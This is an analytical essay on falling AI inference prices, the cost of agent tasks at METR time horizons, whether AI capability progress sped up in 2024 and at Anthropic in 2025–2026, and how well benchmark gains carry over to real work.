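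The price of reaching a given score doesn't fall exactly exponentially. Roodman and Bye found that it drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach the score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the initial rate, the price would fall 5,600-fold in two years. If the rate slows evenly over that time, the price falls about 350-fold. The 13-fold average therefore depends on how many newly reached scores the data contain. The gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between high and low scores may have the same cause, since models reached the high scores more recently.

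Studies of the whole market find much slower price declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by price tier and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. An economy model in 2026 is much better than one from 2023, so this method misses most of the improvement in what customers get for their money.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the posted prices of 3,208 models. A given model's price fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. At equal quality, which Zhu estimated from benchmark results, prices fell by about half each year. That is still far less than 13-fold, probably because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each score.

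| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | score (price per token) | up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | score (price per benchmark run) | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | score (price per question) | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | estimated quality (price per token) | 2025–2026 | 2.1-fold |
| Du | price tier (price per token) | 2020–2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

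Zhu also found that the result depends on the spacing of the quality scale. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. Adjusting prices for quality therefore requires an interval scale, not just a ranking.

### What the prices leave out

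If the price per token halves but a new model writes four times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. Much of a reasoning model's output is tokens that the customer pays for but may never read. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, with some models costing thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. Customers could have matched the old scores for much less, but most of the new models were larger, reasoned for longer and scored higher.

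The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models at a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell about ninefold, but GPT-5.2 cost roughly three times as much per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

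Published prices are often higher than what large customers pay. Providers commonly charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which matters for agents because they reread the same files and instructions at every step. If 90% of an agent's input qualifies for a 90% discount, the customer pays only 19% of the list price for input. Researchers who ignore these discounts will overstate costs, especially for long tasks.

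A price can also fall because the seller accepts a loss. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, said in March that AI labs' margins were still negative. It also reports a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

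Selling at a loss makes prices fall faster than costs only if the losses grow relative to costs. If a company always charges half of what its computing costs, its prices fall at the same rate as its costs. If it charges the full cost one year and half the next, a 13-fold fall in price reflects a 6.5-fold fall in cost.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial check on whether subsidies explain falling prices, because competing hosts have little room to charge far more than their computing costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the price trend for these models, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Subsidies therefore can't explain the whole decline, though they may explain part of it, as may competition or weak demand. In October 2026, Phillips wrote in *The AI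 boom has a new complication* that token prices had tumbled in recent months and that the drop raised questions about the strength of the AI boom.

### Paying for a higher score

Researchers can also plot a single model's score against the money or compute it uses per problem. The spending axis is usually logarithmic, and the points often lie near a straight line. OpenAI published such a chart of o1's scores on AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. According to Epoch AI, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.

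A straight line on that chart means every tenfold increase in spending adds 30 points, so each further 10 points multiplies the cost by about 2.15. If a score of 20% costs $1 a problem, 30% costs $2.15, 50% costs $10, 70% costs $46 and 80% costs $100. Going from 20% to 30% therefore adds $1.15 a problem, while going from 70% to 80% adds $54. A chart with a linear spending axis would show the same model levelling off.

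The line can't remain straight all the way to the maximum score, because another tenfold increase in spending would take the score from 80% to 110%. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert scores to log-odds. On that scale, the gain from 20% to 80% is 2.77 units, or 1.39 for each tenfold increase in spending, and the next tenfold increase would raise the score to 94%.

The slope of the line also helps explain why estimates of how fast prices fall differ so much. Suppose a new model scores 30 points higher than the old one at every level of spending. If the old model needed ten times the money to gain 30 points, the new model reaches any given score for a tenth of the price. On a test where ten times the money adds only 10 points, the new model reaches any given score for a thousandth of the price. The price of a fixed score can therefore fall fastest on tests where extra spending helps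 least, even if models improve equally on all tests.

A score reported without its cost doesn't show where a system sits on the curve of score against cost. ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per task, with cost on a logarithmic axis. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's spending limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving the errors. Someone who saw only the higher score wouldn't know how much extra compute the last 12 points required.

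Reporting score and cost together also settles some comparisons without putting a dollar value on a point. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher and cost less with the provider adapter. When one system scores higher and another is cheaper, the choice depends on the customer. Gundlach and colleagues want all evaluators to publish what their tests cost.

### What agents cost at the limit of their ability

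METR sets no limit on cost when it measures its headline time horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asked how much of the growth in these horizons came from spending more. He divided the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with wages.

METR told Ord that its total spending couldn't be used to answer the question. It wants its time horizons to measure the best a model can do at any price, so it gives each model more compute until the horizon stops rising, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to reach that point. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots time horizon against cost on logarithmic axes. On such a chart, all points with the same hourly rate lie on one straight diagonal line. People stay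 close to one of these lines, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The AI curves climb steeply at first and then flatten.

Ord used "sweet spot" for the point where a model's hourly cost is lowest. Costs at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. The models cost much more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

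These rates also show how a fixed budget limits a time horizon. GPT-5's rate of $13 an hour comes to about $10 for a 45-minute task, and $120 an hour comes to $240 for a two-hour task. A customer who allowed $10 per task would therefore get a horizon of 45 minutes instead of two hours, and would have to spend 24 times as much per task to reach the longer horizon, which is less than three times as long.

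Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't continue and that practical use will fall further behind it. But the chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the cost of o1. Ord thought those models might be several times cheaper than estimated, which could bring o3 back below the human rate.

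Critics also object that Ord's method divides a spending limit by a task length, although most tasks use much less than the limit. The limit has to cover the most expensive successes, often on tasks far longer than the horizon. The critics instead estimated costs from the tokens models actually used, and found that GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. They found no upward trend in cost relative to human wages at models' time horizons. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

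The critics' figures better reflect what a typical success costs, although models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Ord's figures are closer to what a customer must be prepared to spend to get METR's headline performance. The two sets of figures can differ by a factor of ten or more, but the capped horizons suggest that rising spending is not the main reason for METR's trend.

Even if Ord is right about the newest models, their abilities become cheaper over time. Epoch AI replied that Ord's analysis leaves out how quickly this happens, because it covers only models that were the best available at release. If costs fell tenfold each year, a difficult job that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI added that the fall might slow, because small models trained to imitate larger ones seem to be more brittle, and benchmarks probably overstate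 their abilities.

### When capability doubles and cost triples

The cost of the longest tasks AI models can do can rise even as the cost of any given task falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year the best model's time horizon doubles, the cost of a task at that horizon triples, and the cost of any task a model can already do falls tenfold. Suppose also that a person doing the same work costs $100 an hour.

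| Year | Longest task | Cost of that task | Cost per human hour | Cost of a one-hour task | Longest task for $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | $10 | $10 | $10 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 2 hours | $30 | $15 | $1 | 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 4 hours | $90 | $23 | $0.10 | 2.6 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours | $270 | $34 | $0.01 | 4.1 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours | $810 | $51 | under 1 cent | 6.5 hours |
| 6 | 32 hours | $2,430 | $76 | under 1 cent | 10 hours |
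| 7 | 64 hours | $7,290 | $114 | under 1 cent | 17 hours |

Progress is exponential in every column, but at different speeds. For a customer with $10 to spend, the horizon doubles about every 18 months instead of every year. In any given year, a task twice as long costs 30 times as much, because the frontier is three times as expensive and the longer task has had one year less to get cheaper, which adds a factor of ten. Since prices fall tenfold a year, a 30-fold drop takes about a year and a half.

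The yearly doubling determines when AI can first do a job. The earliest users will be people who value the result at far more than a person's wages, or who need it sooner than a person could deliver it.

Cost triples each year while task length doubles, so the AI's hourly rate rises by half each year and passes the human rate in year 7. At a 50% horizon, half the attempts fail. Counting those failures doubles the cost of each success, which makes the AI slightly more expensive than a person as early as year 5. This assumes that detecting failures costs nothing, and METR warns that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate.

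The tenfold price cuts keep that disadvantage short. In year 8, the 64-hour task costs $729, about a ninth of what a person would be paid to do it. If the same rates continued, each year's longest task would take about two months longer than the previous year's to become as cheap as hiring a person. By year 12 the wait would be about 11 months, so adoption would slowly fall behind the frontier.

Total spending on AI can rise even as individual tasks get cheaper, so a growing bill doesn't show that each task costs more. Axios reported in March that companies' total spending on AI was rising as token prices fell, according to Ramp, which tracks business expenses. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

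For routine work, the AI's price soon hardly matters. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the price of finished work also includes retries, the software around the model and the person who approves the result. If checking a one-hour task takes someone 20 minutes, the check costs $33. In year 3 of the example, the AI's part of the job costs 10 cents, so another tenfold price cut would save the customer 9 cents.

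## Did AI progress speed up, or did the tests change?

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which shortened the doubling time from seven months to five. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The dates are approximate. April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the estimate of the slower early pace relies partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI says to treat with caution.

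### Forecasting the next six months

A stricter test came in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which looks for a speed-up on four measures.

| Measure | What goes into it | Did it speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | dozens of benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022 | yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | the logarithm of the horizons from the January 2026 suite | yes |
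| Maths index | answers to individual questions from several maths tests | yes |
| WeirdML | a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets | no |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a straight line. The second is a pair of lines, one for the reasoning models and one for the rest, and the third is a line that may bend once. The other five can all curve upwards. The most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

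A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. For the index, the forecasts began in June 2024. Epoch AI also left out parts of the data to see whether that changed which curve performed best.

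The pair of lines forecast best on the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well, so the study doesn't show exactly how fast progress is now. Epoch AI also chose the pair of lines with hindsight, knowing that reasoning models had arrived. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes.

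### A verdict that depends on the starting scale

Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting any curves. That step decides what counts as acceleration, as two invented histories show.

| Horizon in four successive years | Yearly gain in minutes | Yearly gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16 minutes | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 4, 16, 256 minutes | 2, 12, 240 | 1, 2, 4 |

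Both histories accelerate when measured in minutes, but only the second accelerates on a logarithmic scale. Its growth is exponential even on that scale, so it is a double exponential in minutes. Epoch AI's exponential curve describes this kind of growth when applied to time horizons. Taking logarithms a second time would make the second history look steady and the first look as if it were slowing.

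Epoch AI fitted the logarithm of the horizons, so a straight line in the study means exponential growth in minutes, and the speed-up means that horizons grew faster than exponentially. If Epoch AI had fitted the minutes themselves, even a constant doubling time would have counted as acceleration.

### New tests for new models

Reasoning models arrived just as researchers were publishing many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Perhaps the models kept improving at the old rate and only the tests changed. Newer benchmarks could separate models more sharply, so the same improvement would raise scores more. They could also mainly test what reasoning models do best.

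Epoch's index should handle sharper benchmarks because it adjusts for each one's discrimination, but its estimates of that discrimination may be inaccurate. In Epoch's fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The fit includes a penalty on extreme values, which pulls the slopes together, and without it the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep. If the larger figure is right, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by about a third. The reasoning models' 14 points a year would then be worth about 10.5 of the older points, and their pace would be 1.75 times the non-reasoning models' 6 points a year, not 2.3 times. Estimates without the penalty are noisier, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that sharper tests explain only part of the speed-up.

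METR's suite may be more vulnerable because its shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones need many actions in a row and so separate models more sharply. METR's formula can't account for this difference because it gives each model one slope for all tasks. If models improved steadily, their horizons would then lengthen slowly while they were mastering the short tasks and faster once they reached the long ones. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon got shorter when Barry counted every short task as a success for the model.

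The timing fits less well, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of 4 or 5 minutes in March 2023, well beyond the single actions, and the slope of METR's trend changed about a year and a half later. An advocate could answer that the slope changed gradually, or that a break estimated from a few models may have the wrong date.

WeirdML doesn't help to choose between the explanations. The changed-tests account predicts a straight line on WeirdML, because a single fixed test can't become sharper over time. Epoch AI's explanation for the line is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a bend.

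The maths index is more informative. It contains only maths, so a shift in the mix of subjects can't have changed its trend. Epoch AI also estimated a separate discrimination for each question and let those values vary widely, which should absorb most of the effect of sharper questions, yet the index still sped up. However, its older data depend heavily on one test, MATH Level 5, which separates models less sharply than the later tests. On balance, the speed-up in maths was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

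New data could help show whether progress sped up or the tests changed. METR could refit its trend without the single actions and check whether the trend still bends. Evaluators could run 2023 models on 2026 tests and 2026 models on 2023 tests, so that many models have scores linking the old tests to the new ones. The most useful addition would be to give every model since GPT-4 the same set of tasks outside maths and programming, such as legal or editorial work marked by people.

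### Which company sped up, and when

If sharper tests explained the speed-up, every company's progress should appear to speed up at about the same time, because all the models take the same tests. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Scores from Epoch AI support this, though rates calculated from only a first and a last model are crude.

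| Company | From | To | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

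This is good evidence that sharper tests are not the main cause, but weaker evidence against the explanation that the tests favour reasoning. If they do, each company's line would bend when that company changed its training.

The table also shows how a record can start rising faster when one company overtakes another, even if both have been improving in a straight line and neither has sped up. Revenue shows a similar effect. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

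### More releases, more records

Companies now release models more often, which alone can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by exactly 1 point a month. The company releases a model every January for two years and then switches to monthly releases.

| Year | Releases | Average score of the best public model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
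| 3 | 12 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 41.5 | 12 |

Year 3 looks like a burst of progress because improvements that already exist no longer take up to a year to reach the public. Frequent releases also produce more lucky scores. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five equally good models will score about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of twenty about 2.8.

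Epoch AI checked for these effects by preparing its data in four ways. One version used every model that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day equal weight, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. In the invented example, the straight lines give 12 points every year, so the false burst disappears. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so more frequent releases probably didn't cause the 2024 speed-up.

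### Inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a second speed-up, this time only at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

The main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that AECI uses Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic document, says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a point on AECI isn't equivalent to a point on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2's score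 of 179.4 on AECI therefore can't be compared directly with the 164 that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored on Epoch's index.

METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

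Epoch's public scores give a similar range for Anthropic. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, they rose by about 13 points a year. Fable 5 then raised the pace to 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. No Anthropic model beat Fable 5 in the ten weeks to mid-August. Including those weeks lowers the pace to 18 points a year and the ratio to 1.4, which removes almost half of the apparent speed-up.

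The public scores could also reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. But a jump combined with a smaller change of pace also fits well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart that way and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The distinction matters for forecasts because only a steeper slope keeps adding points beyond the old trend. dprkay also suspects that indices like AECI favour straight lines, because benchmark designers and developers react to each other.

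METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which are the kind of work that benchmarks measure best.

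The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes reported that AI systems hadn't yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

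Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report quotes one Anthropic researcher whose favoured explanation appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

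Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI help had doubled Anthropic's pace, something similar should have happened at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. AI could also speed up progress by helping researchers choose better experiments, but the comparison is still an indirect reason to doubt METR's 80%.

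### An expansion that can happen only once

Reinforcement learning may explain both companies' speed-ups. Developers once used very little of their training compute for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 40-fold a year. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two, and after that it can grow only fourfold a year. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of index points, the index would then rise about 60% more slowly, enough to undo a two- to threefold speed-up.

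Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a version of this argument and adds that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers, so those tools can't have caused the change in 2024. nostalgebraist extends the argument to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up of roughly twofold, and Anthropic's may come from the same expansion of reinforcement learning, a year or so later. Anthropic had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, so the argument has to be about how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used, not when it first used it.

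METR's findings count somewhat against this explanation. It had access to Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training and still concluded that faster scaling wasn't the cause. But the figures aren't public, and better reinforcement learning methods could have had a similar effect without extra compute.

The expansion has also lasted longer than the simple example allows, since the industry's record on Epoch's index showed no lasting slowdown up to September 2026. A slowdown may only be delayed. In dprkay's view, reinforcement learning's share of compute is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. But pretraining could take over as the source of gains, since its loss has been falling faster in 2026.

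If a one-time expansion explains Anthropic's faster pace, its line should eventually flatten again. If AI research assistance explains it, the line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's should steepen too. Neither had happened by early December. GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the old industry line in September. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scores 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That gap is roughly three months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year.

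## Do gains on these measures carry over to real work?

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Tasks that software can check are easier to train on, because in reinforcement learning every attempt has to be graded. Grading a million attempts would cost $100 with an automatic test that costs a hundredth of a cent per run, and $50 million with an expert who spends half an hour on each at $100 an hour. Even an expert may not know for months whether a choice of research direction was right.

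An agent can also use the check while it works. A coding agent runs the tests, sees a failure and tries again, which greatly raises its chance of finishing a long task. An agent drafting a business strategy gets no such signal.

Benchmark designers also need tasks that are easy to score, so they choose the same kinds of task. The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's tasks as well defined, self-contained and easily verified, unlike much of what people do at work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Benchmarks therefore mostly test the kinds of work on which training is most effective.

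Using gains on one kind of work to predict gains on another can produce a large error even if both improve steadily. In the five-model example, ability rose by 1.5 units a year and task length grew eightfold. If ability at hard-to-check work rose by only 0.5 units a year, task length there would double each year. After three years, the first horizon would have grown 512-fold and the second eightfold. Both curves are exponential, but using the first to predict the second would overestimate it by a factor of 64.

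METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some evidence of such a gap inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program or finding security flaws. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or a model of an adversary's behaviour. But the report compares performance at a single point in time, and METR added open-ended tasks to its suite only in November 2026, so neither can yet show whether ability on such tasks is growing more slowly.

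### The same trend at different heights

In mid-2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons on METR's own suite, whose tasks then ranged from 1 second to 16 hours, with those on benchmarks for other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. For visual computer use, where a model operates a screen as a person would, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Questions about videos gave no usable horizon.

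The software horizon was then about an hour and a half, so the computer-use horizon was between one and two minutes. Results on *OSWorld*, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, are consistent with that. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people scored about 73% on it with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems then scored a little over 40%. The same systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

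METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels. If two fields have the same doubling time, a 40- to 100-fold gap between them is a delay of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Computer use would then be three to four years behind software at seven months per doubling, or about two years behind at four months. The two fields would be parallel lines on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis in minutes, software would already be climbing steeply while computer use still looked flat.

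### What experienced workers would accept

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of work. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and used GPT-4 to select more than 6,000 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They prepared about 12,000 examples of these tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

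Across all models, 60% of the answers reached that standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share that reached the standard ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial text component.

Longer tasks were harder for the models, but only slightly. With *t* as the time a person needs in minutes, the fitted curve is

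log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t

so a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. The table shows what that difference means if both curves pass through the same point at 100 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Survey's slope | METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 73% | 93% |
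| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 55% | 35% |

Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern a "crashing wave" because each new model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a narrow band of task lengths. They call the pattern they found a "rising tide" because newer models improve by about the same amount at every length.

The researchers checked several explanations for the difference. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope, from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the survey's curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The researchers think it more likely that the kinds of task differ. The scoring probably matters as well, since a person reading an answer may miss a mistake that a test would catch. The study also asked models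 to keep answers under 700 words, which may have removed much of the work that makes a two-day job take two days.

### Ten points or a 47-fold increase

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to about 70%. The study estimates that the success rate rises by 8 to 10 percentage points a year and that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. It also estimates that task length doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's trend.

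At that rate, the length of task that models complete 60% of the time would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours over the same 15 months, so the ten-point gain is equivalent to a 47-fold increase in task length.

The survey's short doubling time comes from its flat success curve. Doubling the length of a task lowers a model's log-odds of success by only 0.08 in the survey, and the models gained about 0.36 a year, enough to offset 4.4 doublings. On METR's slope, a doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.33, so the same yearly gain would offset 1.1 doublings and the doubling time would be about 11 months. A short doubling time can therefore mean that models improved quickly or that task length has little effect on success. Mertens and colleagues prefer the change in success rates for this reason, and their figures do not support the idea that models improve faster at everyday work than at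 METR's tasks.

If the trend continued, the best models would do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030, and 78% to 91% of them better than an average worker. The forecast levels off near 100% because the researchers assume steady growth in log-odds. They treat the forecast as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models in the survey date from 2025, so it can't show whether the faster progress of 2026 reached this kind of work.

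The survey's prompts also included everything the models needed. Workers usually have to find the right file or ask a colleague first, so the real job is harder than the survey's version. But agents that can open files and run programs might have done better than models that could only answer in text.

### Asking models for judgment

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks with no answer key. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) also used a test of conceptual reasoning, drawn from a dataset of rated arguments, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

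These results are good evidence that a working-week horizon on software tasks doesn't give a model a researcher's judgment, but they are weak evidence about the trend. "Useful" is an all-or-nothing grade, and designing a good evaluation requires several sound decisions. Models could get better at each decision for years while the score stayed at zero, as on the 100-step tasks in the earlier example, and the score could then rise quickly. Tests of how well models score arguments should show gradual change better, because agreement with human ratings can rise by small amounts.

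Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to report how often agents complete tasks for the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and it excludes requests whose outcome is unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

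A second report is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's figures for tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

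Fitting METR's type of curve to the two bands gives a rough 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate it would take a year and a half to double. Agents gained more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve became flatter and the 80% point barely moved. These estimates are only a guide, because each curve rests on two numbers and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the same office could report rapid exponential growth or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate it chose.

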